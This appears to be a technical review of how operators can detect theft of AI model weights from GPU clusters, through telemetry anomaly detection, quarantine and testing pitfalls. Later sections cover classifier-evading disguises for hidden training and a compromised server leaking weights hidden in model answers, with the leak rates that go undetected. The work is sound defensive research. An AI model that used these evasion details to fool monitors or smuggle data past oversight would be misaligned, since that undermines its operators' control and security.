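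*FedMon* (Zehra, Syed and Faseeha, 2025) combines an autoencoder and an isolation forest to analyze system calls and network events from three Kubernetes clusters, and reports 94% precision and 91% recall. The clusters share updates to the detection model but not raw data, which could help companies learn from each other without exposing their telemetry. Precision would be lower in a cluster where attacks are much rarer than in the test.

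### When normal activity changes

A detector's baseline for normal activity goes out of date when a company releases a new model, updates its serving software or changes its hardware, which is called drift. The two changes to Lablup's checkpoint schedule are examples.

Operators know about most of these changes in advance. Kubernetes records which software version each pod runs, so a detector can keep a separate baseline for each version. A new version has no history, but before release the operator can replay recorded requests to it on a few isolated nodes. Ten nodes produce 28,800 harmless windows in a day, enough to compute p-values as low as about 1 in 29,000.

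A detector can also update itself continuously, as Unveil does. This handles gradual drift well, but it risks learning an intruder's activity as normal. *Refine* (Sencan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from such contamination. When faults made up 10% of Prodigy's training data on Eclipse, its F1 fell from 0.90 to below 0.55. In a smaller test with a real application, a model trained on 28 healthy samples identified both slow runs. When four samples from one slow run were added to the training data, the model missed every sample from the other.

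The remedy, Refine, trains an autoencoder briefly, removes the 5% of samples with the largest errors, and repeats. This works because an autoencoder learns common patterns before unusual ones. Starting from 10% contamination, Refine raised the F1 score from 0.19 to 0.88. It also discarded about 40% of the healthy samples, which increases false alarms. Its standard procedure uses labelled data to decide when to stop.

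Contamination can also raise the p-value of a real theft. Suppose that 9 of the 999 windows assumed to be harmless come from a theft. A new window from a similar theft might score lower than all nine, which would raise its p-value from 0.001 to 0.01. Bashari and colleagues show that contamination usually makes a detector miss more attacks rather than raise more false alarms. An analyst should check a limited number of the highest-scoring windows, perhaps 50, and remove only the real attacks. The researchers advise against simply deleting the highest scores, because some belong to harmless windows and removing those makes the threshold too low.

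The effect of this contamination depends on how long the theft lasts. A copy that takes 288 seconds contaminates about ten of the 86,400 windows that a node produces in a month. A leak lasting 188 days could be present in every window of a month's training data, and neither remedy would work because the leak would no longer be unusual. A baseline from before the intruder arrived would still expose it, if the leak changes the readings at all. Operators should keep some old baselines and check each new one against them before accepting it. They should investigate any unexplained rise in bytes per token between two baselines, even if it happened too slowly to set off an alarm.

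### Combining the evidence

An alarm from one source usually has several possible explanations, and records from other sources can rule some of them out. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the GPUs on one serving node send out a combined 1 GB/s over PCIe for five minutes, or 300 GB in total:

1. The request log shows few long conversations, so the server was probably not moving saved cache to main memory.
2. The node's switch port sent out about 300 GB more than usual over the same period, so the data left the node.
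3. Flow records give a destination that no approved backup or deployment uses.
4. The Kubernetes audit log shows that somebody opened a shell in the pod at 1:50, and the maintenance schedule has no entry for it.

After the first step, a fault is still a reasonable explanation. After the fourth, the operator should cut the connection before investigating further.

Alerts can also come from the audit log alone. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends learning a baseline of normal activity for each AI agent's account and flagging new kinds of request, access to new namespaces and unusual request rates. The same check would suit accounts that can read model weights.

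Requiring two sources to agree reduces false alarms, but often by less than it would if their errors were independent. If a GPU detector and a network detector each independently flagged 1% of harmless windows, both would flag the same window only once in 10,000, but routine events such as loading a model can set off both. Requiring agreement would also miss every theft of weights directly from storage. It is better to define a combination of signals for each route, such as outgoing PCIe and network traffic for a copy from GPU memory, and a full checkpoint read with no GPU load for a copy from storage.

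Operators also have to decide how many alarms they can investigate. Bidollahkhani and colleagues combined GPU readings with the cluster's job records and compared detectors under a fixed limit on alarms. A theft detector could likewise rank each day's alarms and send analysts as many of the top ones as they have time to check. Violations of strict rules should bypass the ranking.

### What Kubernetes can do in response

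*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a single, rehearsed action that shuts down a compromised agent. It revokes the agent's credentials, reduces its running pods to zero, applies a network policy that quarantines it, and ends its gateway sessions. An operator could use much the same steps for a pod that appears to be leaking weights. Isolating the pod before deleting it would stop the leak and give investigators time to copy the evidence in its memory, which deletion would destroy.

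Network policies can only add permissions, so a new policy that allows nothing does not override an existing one that lets a pod reach the internet. To isolate the pod, the operator has to change its labels so that the permissive policy no longer applies to it.

The transfer may continue even after the quarantine is applied. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the networking software determines whether a new policy closes existing connections. The policy can also take some time to reach every node, and Kubernetes does not report when it has reached them all. An operator should test the quarantine in advance by starting a large dummy transfer, applying the policy and measuring how many more bytes get out.

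Quarantining a pod does not stop an intruder who controls the whole node, or one who uses a stolen storage password from outside the cluster. If the intruder controls the node, the operator can disable the node's switch port or block its traffic at the gateway. If the intruder has a storage password, the operator has to revoke it and end any sessions that already use it.

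## How should a detector be tested when real thefts are missing?

An operator can train a detector on harmless telemetry alone but needs some kind of attack to test it. Nobody has yet published a convincing test of whether GPU counters can reveal weight theft. The closest substitute is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, in which Rahman and Tajdari used the same counters to decide whether a GPU was training a model. They also tried over five rounds to fool their own detector, so their test design is a good starting point.

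### Detecting hidden training

Some proposals for regulating AI would restrict large training runs, so a regulator would need to know if a company was training a model in secret. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

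They read nine NVML counters once a second and split the readings into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. For each window they calculated 166 features, such as average power draw, how regularly power rose and fell, and how fast memory filled up.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified each window as "training" or "not training". Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether average power is above 300 W, that leads to one of these labels. A single tree tends to fit its own examples too closely, so the forest averages the results of many different trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of windows, and each question is chosen from a few randomly selected features. The average gives a probability that the window contains training, and the operator decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. Unlike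 an isolation forest, a random forest needs labelled examples of both kinds of activity.

To test the forest, the researchers used a grouped split:

1. They divided the runs into five groups, keeping all the windows from any one run in the same group.
2. They trained the forest on four groups and tested it on the fifth.
3. They repeated this until each group had served as the test.

The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and had a false positive rate of 3.06%. Shorter windows barely changed the accuracy, which was 98.15% at five seconds.

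Simpler methods did worse. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8%. The researchers also tried to recognise training by how many calculations a program does for each byte it reads from memory, but in 101 of 286 inference set-ups, that ratio fell within the normal range for training.

### New hardware and new disguises

A company that buys a new type of GPU has no history for it. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari trained the forest on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine held-out models and above 99% for the B200. Variety in the training data mattered, because a forest trained on only one consumer GPU often had accuracy below 50% on data-centre chips.

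These results are better than the overall 98.2%, apparently because they cover only undisguised work. Many of the programs ran on several GPU models, so the test varied the hardware much more than the work.

In the harder test, the researchers grouped their disguises into 20 families, trained the forest on 19 of them along with all the ordinary runs, and tested it on the twentieth. The table compares the results with those of a forest trained without any disguises. When a family was in the training data, the forest detected it 100% of the time.

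| Broad class of disguise | Families | Detected with no disguises in training | Detected with only this family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other work | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Making training look like inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
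| Spreading the work over several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | Not tested | 43–87% |

The average accuracy for a family left out of training was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the last row. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, give this average as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy across all the runs.

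Even 92.2% may be optimistic. When a disguise evaded the forest, the researchers sometimes added features designed to catch it. Those features remained when the researchers later left that disguise out of the training data, so the forest was still partly designed to catch it.

Gargiulo and Kulp ran a similar test with four disguises on one H200 GPU, using a probe on its power cable that took 10 million readings a second. Their classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time when they were missing from its training data, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the AI model. When the training data included the fourth disguise but left out the AI model, detection rose to 86–100%, so a new disguise was a harder test than a new model. They later raised the fourth disguise's detection rate to 98–100% by writing a rule specifically for it, so that result doesn't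 measure how well the detector handles a new disguise.

### What carries over to theft

Rahman and Tajdari expect defenders to keep the advantage because training unavoidably takes more computation than inference. Working backwards through the model to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as processing the text, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference. Someone disguising training can spread the energy use over time or train less, but can't avoid the extra computation.

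Copying weights has no such requirement. The nearest equivalent is that a certain number of bytes must leave the cluster, which shows up more reliably in network counters than in a GPU's power draw. This constraint is weaker, since a thief can compress the weights or send them slowly.

The accuracy figures don't apply to theft detection either. The forest misclassified inference and other work as training at a rate of 3.06%, but a theft detector might misclassify ordinary work as copying at a much higher or lower rate. The runs also left out inference for many users at once, which is the main job of a commercial cluster, and none used more than eight GPUs.

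An operator can still use the same test design, grouping the data by run and leaving out one GPU model or one kind of attack at a time. Simulated transfers would replace the disguises.

### Altered attacks and new attacks

Testers can create "new" attacks by slightly changing old ones, for instance by running the same copying script at ten speeds. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested whether such variants are a fair substitute for attacks of an unfamiliar kind. The study used a corrected version of a well-known public dataset of network flows, with six families of attack, including password guessing and floods of traffic. Zaro set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows, then measured how well the detectors caught more examples of known attacks, known attacks altered to escape detection, and whole families missing from training.

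| Detector | Known attacks | Altered known attacks, worst case | Families missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.7% | 76% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 100% | 99.7% | 40% |
| Small convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 26% |
| Small transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 23% |
| Isolation forest, harmless data only | – | – | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder, harmless data only | – | – | 4.6% |

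All four trained detectors looked excellent when tested on the altered attacks, but three of them missed most of the attacks from new families. The results also varied by chance between training runs. Zaro trained each detector five times on different samples, and the transformer detected 88% of the unfamiliar botnet traffic in one version and none in the other four. An operator who trained the transformer only once could have concluded either that it caught most of this traffic or that it caught none.

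The four detectors trained on attacks all caught one new family, floods from many machines at once, probably because their training data still included floods from single machines. The isolation forest and the autoencoder, which were trained without attacks, caught less than 1% of it. Detecting a new attack therefore depends on how closely it resembles one in the training data. For weight theft, running one script at ten speeds only produces variants of a known attack. Training only on thefts that copy weights from storage, then testing on thefts that copy them from GPU memory, comes closer to testing on a new family.

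The last two rows suggest that detectors trained only on harmless data perform poorly. Harmless traffic includes many odd flows, and at a 1% false positive rate an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to be detected. However, none of the six families was data theft, and a detector built around outgoing bytes could do better against a large copy than these general-purpose ones did.

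### Errors that make a detector look better

Security research has a poor record on testing. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. Four kinds of error matter most for a theft detector.

If an operator splits windows at random between training and test data, windows from the same run end up in both, and the detector can score well by recognising the run. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) examined an extreme case in which windows of 700 readings started one reading apart, so neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their content. With random splits, starting windows 100 readings apart instead of two lowered precision by a median of 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1, although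 part of the drop came from having less training data. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), one detector found 94% of attacks with a random split but only 80% when the researchers held out whole recording sessions.

Rahman and Tajdari's grouped split avoids this error, but it still allows different runs of the same program in both the training and test sets. They ran each program about nine times on average. In a stricter test on undisguised work, they kept all runs of the tested program out of training, and accuracy was 97.6%.

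A random split between training and test data lets a detector learn from events later than those it is tested on, which hides the effect of software updates and changing demand. A deployed detector can learn only from the past. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of the traffic and tested on the rest, the false positive rate rose from the intended 1% to as much as 1.6%. In a cluster that produces 2.88 million windows a day, that difference means up to about 17,000 more false alarms a day. Even with a split by date, information from the test period can leak into training. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, warns that windows can straddle the dividing line and that researchers may scale the readings with averages taken from the whole dataset.

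**Point adjustment can make a useless detector look good.** Under this scoring rule, a detector that flags any window of an attack gets credit for all of them. Suppose a test has 10,000 windows, a theft fills 960 of them, and a detector flags 1% of windows at random. It flags about ten theft windows and 90 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.02. But it is almost certain to flag at least one theft window, and point adjustment then counts all 960 as detected. Precision rises to 91%, recall to 100% and F1 to 0.96.

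One alarm may be enough to stop a theft, so the rule has a sensible basis, but it mistakenly counts one lucky alarm as 960 successes and each false alarm only once. It is better to count the theft as a single event and report false alarms separately. An operator can also require the alarm to come early. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scoring methods, describes a version of the rule that gives credit only if the detector flags the attack within a set number of steps.

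*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the measures that researchers have adopted instead. A single random detector could not easily get a high score on any of them. But under one measure, the best of three random detectors reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the test series. Anyone who trains a detector several times should therefore report every result, not just the best.

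A threshold chosen to give the best score on the test attacks, like the one behind Prodigy's F1 of 0.95, will look better than one chosen in advance. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that each look at the test results can also influence the next choice of model, feature or threshold, even if no test data enters the training set. The remedy is to tune on one set of simulated thefts and keep another set unused until the end.

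The choice of measure also affects how good a detector appears. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless item. In Zaro's study, XGBoost scored a high 0.949 on this measure for port scans missing from training, but it detected only 10% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Most of the scans scored higher than most harmless traffic but below the top 1% of it, and an operator has time to investigate only the highest-scoring items.

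### How the test changed the result for mining detectors

Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, measured how such choices affect detectors for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. They found no public dataset of mining in the cloud, so they used two older datasets instead: DS2OS, which contains traffic between internet-connected devices, and NSL-KDD, which contains records of network connections. Neither includes Kubernetes telemetry, so the results are better evidence about testing than about mining.

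The researchers trained six common types of classifier. These are the results for XGBoost:

| Dataset | Set-up | Accuracy | F1 for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS2OS | All 12 columns of data | 99.996% | 0.999 |
| DS2OS | Without the time of each record | Not given | 0.90 |
| DS2OS | Five columns that describe behaviour | 96.3% | 0.59 |
| NSL-KDD | Random split, familiar attacks | 99.9% | Not given |
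| NSL-KDD | Official test set, some new attacks | 80.5% | 0.80 |

The near-perfect score in the first row came mostly from the timestamps. Whoever recorded DS2OS ran the attacks in blocks, so the time of a record was almost enough to tell whether it was an attack. Simulated thefts could easily have the same problem. If an engineer runs all of them on the same night, a detector could learn to recognise that night from the room temperature or the software version.

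In the third row, accuracy still looks high because only 2.8% of the test records were attacks. The detector found 97% of the attacks, but 57% of its alarms were false. Chakravorty and Elsayed also calculated an average F1 score, weighted by the number of attack and normal records. It was 0.97, which hides the high share of false alarms.

On the NSL-KDD network intrusion dataset, all six classifiers scored above 99.5% with a random split, but between 77% and 80% on the official test set. XGBoost missed every example of several new attacks. It also missed all 1,231 examples of password guessing, which appeared only 53 times in the training data. A company that adds a handful of red-team thefts to its training data therefore can't assume that its detector will recognise them.

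### Why a 3% false positive rate is too high

Rahman and Tajdari's forest had a precision of 97% and the DS2OS detector had 43%, although their false positive rates were similar, at 3.1% and 3.8%. The precisions differed mainly because well over half of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were training, while attacks were rare in DS2OS. Thefts in a real cluster would be far rarer than those attacks.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security, using the example of a small office that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and flags one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore them. The false positive rate therefore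 limits such a detector much more than the detection rate does.

A detector that scores 1,000 GPUs every 30 seconds scores 2.88 million windows a day, so a false positive rate of 3.06% gives about 88,000 false alarms a day. Suppose that a theft affects one GPU for eight hours, which is 960 windows, and the detector flags every one of them. Then

precision = 960 / (960 + 88,000) ≈ 1%

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision, theft of 960 windows | Precision, theft of 10 windows |
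|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 88,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 29,000 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 2,900 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 29 | 97% | 26% |
| 3.5 in 10 million | 1 | 99.9% | 91% |

To raise only one false alarm a day, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 3.5 in 10 million, which is 88,000 times lower than the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured. The table also overstates long-run precision, because it covers only a day on which a theft takes place. If a 960-window theft happens once a year, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 produces about 10,500 false alarms a year, and precision falls from 97% on the day of the theft to 8% over the year.

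The figure of 88,000 is only illustrative, because the calculation borrows its starting rate from a different task. The calculation also counts each window as a separate event. Errors cluster within runs, so an operator can merge neighbouring alarms from one GPU into a single incident. If false alarms came in unbroken two-hour stretches, the 88,000 flagged windows would amount to about 370 incidents a day, which is still far too many.

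Clustering also makes the measured rate less certain. The 3.06% comes from at most 537 runs without training, however many windows they contain. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) studied this effect in recordings of people's movements in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*. Overlapping the windows more gave them nearly four times as many windows from the same recordings, but less than twice as much information about a classifier's accuracy.

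Confirming a very low false positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent windows, then at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate of 3.5 in 10 million would take about 8.6 million independent windows. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs produces that many windows in three days, but since they aren't independent, the test should run for at least several weeks.

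### A test plan

An operator could combine these lessons in a test that takes a few months:

1. **Train and tune on the past.** Use the first two months of telemetry for training and the next two weeks to set the threshold. Then freeze the detector, including its features.
2. **Measure false alarms on a later month.** Leave a gap of at least one window so that no readings fall on both sides. The month should include backups, crashes, a new model release and ordinary debugging.
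3. **Inject transfers.** During that month, copy dummy weight files out of the cluster at several sizes and speeds, from storage and from GPU memory, on idle and busy nodes. Choose the times at random.
4. **Add harmless twins.** For some of the injected transfers, run the same script to an approved destination. If the detector flags both equally often, it may have learned to recognise the script instead of the theft.
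5. **Compare with a simple rule.** Run a plain limit on outgoing bytes over the same data. If it does as well as the learned detector, use the rule, because staff can understand its alarms.

The third step has a precedent in *Malicious Overtones* (Powell, 2019), which trained a detector on the number of bytes each machine sent and received, then tested it with simulated thefts that varied in timing and volume. The detector's false positive rate was below 2%. It generally worked well on an office workstation but had trouble on a web server, which sends out a lot of data in normal use. A model server also answers outside requests all day, so the operator should report results for serving nodes separately from those for quieter machines.

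A slow transfer of a large file could take weeks, so the operator can instead record a short transfer and add its bytes to readings of harmless activity from other days. This is reasonable for network counters, because they measure total traffic. It is less reliable for power and utilisation, because a copy may affect a busy GPU differently from an idle one, so those tests need real transfers.

If the detector also learns from simulated thefts, the operator should train it several times with something different left out each time:

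| Left out of training | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Every copy by one route, such as GPU memory | Detection of a kind of theft nobody thought to simulate |
| One range of speeds or sizes | Detection between and beyond the tested values |
| All scripts by one engineer | Whether the detector depends on one person's habits |
| One GPU model | Readiness for new hardware |

The first row will probably have the lowest figure, and that figure is the best guide to how the detector would perform against an unfamiliar attack. The operator should publish it alongside the figure for familiar transfers and include the result of each training run.

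The number of transfers limits what the test can show. If the detector catches all 30 transfers of one type, the true detection rate could still be as low as 90%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is above 99% would take about 300 transfers caught without a miss.

For each transfer, the operator should also record the time from the first byte to the first alarm. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) recommends reporting this for live detectors, though many studies give only accuracy. The results must include transfers that never raise an alarm, because averaging only the detected transfers would make a detector that misses slow thefts look fast. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) includes the missed transfers when it calculates the median detection time.

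The alarm time means little unless it is compared with how long the copy takes. Copying 225 GB at 1 Gbit/s takes 30 minutes. If the alarm comes after four minutes and staff need another 20 to cut the connection, 80% of the file has gone. This would count as a detection in ordinary scoring, but the thief may already have enough of the file to be dangerous. The share of the file that had left when the transfer stopped is a more useful measure, so some tests should run until somebody actually blocks the connection.

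Finally, the operator should merge neighbouring false alarms, report how many remain per day, and compare that number with the staff available. If each takes 15 minutes to check, 29 a day will fill one analyst's working hours. Some detectors produce a ranking instead of alarms. Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues (2016) ranked the machines in a network of about 10,000 by how suspicious their traffic looked, in *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection*. For a detector of this kind, the operator should report how often the machine with the injected transfer was among the few that analysts had time to check that day.

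## Can a slow leak through a model's ordinary answers be detected?

Brown and colleagues modelled a compromised server that hides pieces of the weights in the wording of its answers. Its GPU load and traffic volume can stay normal, so the operator has to check the content of the answers.

An operator can search the model's answers for odd patterns, such as long strings of numbers, or use a second language model to flag improbable text. These methods catch only crude attempts, because hidden data can sit in text that looks ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues (November 2025), proposes a stricter check that recomputes a sample of answers to see whether the model would have written them.

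### How inference verification works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server then picks one at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Another server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens, which makes the choices checkable:

1. A trusted log records each prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code.
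2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of answers, in a way the thief can't predict.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the answer together. One pass gives the probabilities at every position.
4. At each position, it applies the recorded seed to work out which token the model should have picked.
5. It compares that token with the one the customer received, and scores any mismatch by how easily a small numerical error could explain it.

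The third step stops one harmless difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison. If the verifier wrote its own answer and chose a different word early on, everything after it would differ too. Because the verifier always continues from the original text, each difference affects only one position.

### Why honest servers disagree

A GPU rounds its result after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

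*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model can produce slightly different numbers for the same prompt depending on how many other requests are processed with it. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and GPU software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch.

These errors change the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly tied. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched between servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and about 95% of the points in the resulting texts had only one continuation. For Llama-3.1-8B on a server they controlled, the figure was 99.8%.

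Operators can force the GPU to add in a fixed order, but this is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed repeatable results cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Their system pads every batch to the same size while it generates answers, which raised throughput by 15–324% over the fixed-order method. It guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software, so an operator with several types of GPU would still have to tolerate some mismatches.

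### How much could still leak

A verifier that tolerates honest mismatches leaves some room for hidden data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues bound the leak by counting the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position:

largest possible leak in bits = sum over all positions of log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

A position where two tokens are acceptable can carry one bit, while one with a single acceptable token carries nothing. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, a thief can leak at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 if every token were allowed. This limit assumes that the thief exploits every acceptable token perfectly, so a real leak would probably be slower.

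The researchers tested this on two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification cut the possible leak to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

That 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who can use all of the outgoing text. Brown and colleagues already limited their thief to 10% of it. Lowering that limit to 0.5% would slow the theft 20-fold, which would still lengthen it from 188 days to more than ten years.

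The false positive rate is less clear, because it is below 10⁻² (1%) in the paper's abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in its introduction. The rate is per token, so if errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token at the lower rate, and 99% at the higher one. Either would be far too many for staff to investigate individually. The researchers let each operator decide how to combine the flags.

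### Evidence that multiplies

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, by Ines Ortega-Fernandez, Mateusz Kowalczyk and Keri Warr (October 2026), combines weak signs of a leak from many answers in an e-process, which is a running measure of evidence. When nothing is leaking, the e-process has an expected value of at most 1, no matter when the operator decides to stop and check it. It usually starts at 1 and is multiplied by a new factor after each answer. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) gives the usual sufficient condition for keeping the expected value within this limit. On harmless data, the expected next value, given everything so far, must be no higher than the current value.

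Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain this as gambling. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets that the server is misbehaving, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if it is not. In that case, the monitor has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 200, since otherwise the average winnings would exceed the stake. The money measures the evidence against the server, so if the operator raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. By contrast, an ordinary test that flags 1% of harmless items will raise false alarms for as long as it runs.

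Suppose that at most 5% of honest answers contain a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain. The monitor multiplies its evidence by 4.8 when an answer contains one and by 0.8 when it doesn't. For an honest server at the 5% limit, the expected factor is

0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1

With α at 0.5%, the alarm threshold is 200:

| Answer | Unusual mismatch? | Factor | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
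| 1 | Yes | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | No | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Yes | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 4 | No | 0.8 | 14.7 |
| 5 | Yes | 4.8 | 70.8 |
| 6 | Yes | 4.8 | 340 |

No single answer here would justify an alarm, but the sixth takes the evidence past 200.

### The October 2026 test

To identify unusual answers, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured how close the top two candidates were at each mismatch, as well as checking for mismatches. Rounding easily reverses a near-tie but rarely a wide gap. Checking for mismatches alone was inadequate because 41–87% of harmless answers contained one, depending on the model. The monitor runs seven e-processes, each with a different minimum gap, and averages them.

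For each model, the researchers used 125 harmless answers to set the gaps and another 125 to set an upper limit on how often harmless answers exceed them. They allowed a 0.5% chance that these limits were too low and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm if the limits were correct, for a total of 1%.

They tested two kinds of attacker. The first didn't know the seeds and leaked 0.10–0.18 bits per token. The monitor detected this attacker in every test stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. The second knew the seeds and could make its changes look more like rounding errors. This table shows the share of those streams that the monitor detected within 250 answers, at three leak rates for each model:

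| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, a design many large commercial models use. Their honest mismatches were three to four times as common, perhaps because a tiny numerical change can send a token to a different part of the network. The researchers warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

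None of the harmless streams raised an alarm. A different alarm, set to go off at the first token that Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues' method classifies as dangerous, went off in 98–100% of harmless streams and missed the first attacker completely. However, the 1,000 streams in each test reused the same 250 answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

The leaks that escaped detection were very slow. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, with 200,000 accounts and about 4.5 bytes of text per token, a leak of 0.03 bits per token comes to about 5 MB a day. At that rate, leaking the 225 GB copy of the example model would take roughly 120 years. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 30 answers. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only that key, so operators should keep backup keys off the servers that answer customers.

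### Learning from harmless traffic alone

The monitor needed no examples of theft for training. It set its limits using 250 harmless answers per model, and averaging the seven e-processes meant that no attack data was needed to choose the best gap. The average is always at least a seventh of the strongest e-process, so averaging loses little evidence.

More harmless data would also make the monitor more sensitive. If none of 125 calibration answers contains a certain kind of mismatch, the monitor must still allow for that mismatch in up to 5.6% of honest answers. An operator could easily collect 12,500 clean answers, which would lower that limit to about 0.06%.

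### Does the calibration carry over to live traffic?

The 1% guarantee holds only if live traffic resembles the calibration traffic in its prompts, model, hardware and software. If a software update raised the share of honest answers that look unusual from a 5% limit to 10%, a false alarm would be almost certain. A monitor that sized its bets well would reach 200 after about 260 honest answers.

There are good reasons to expect such shifts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues processed one request at a time, but in a busy service, changing batches are the most common source of numerical noise. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same models on different GPUs and serving software. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one software package running the model as specified differed from the reference about as much as a deliberate cut in numerical precision did. When they matched the verifier's hardware and software to the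 server's, they could again detect even small faults in that model. An operator should therefore calibrate each combination of model, GPU and software under real load, and repeat the calibration after updates. As with any learned baseline, the operator must know that the server is uncompromised during calibration.

The monitor and the leak also started together in the test. In practice, the monitor might run for months before a leak begins, and it sizes its bets from the average of all the answers so far. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 harmless answers were unusual, the limit is 5%, and a leak then makes half of all answers unusual. The average would take about 890 more answers to pass 5%, and the monitor would not bet until then. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new e-process at every step and adding them up. This gives a weaker guarantee, which limits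 how often false alarms occur on average instead of the chance of ever having one.

### The cost of recomputing answers

Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because the verifier processes all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking is three to five times faster. For short prompts, checking 1% of answers would add 0.2–0.3% to the total computing, and checking all of them would add 20–33%.

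The number of answers that need checking for a useful sample doesn't depend on the size of the service. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculate that if 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100.

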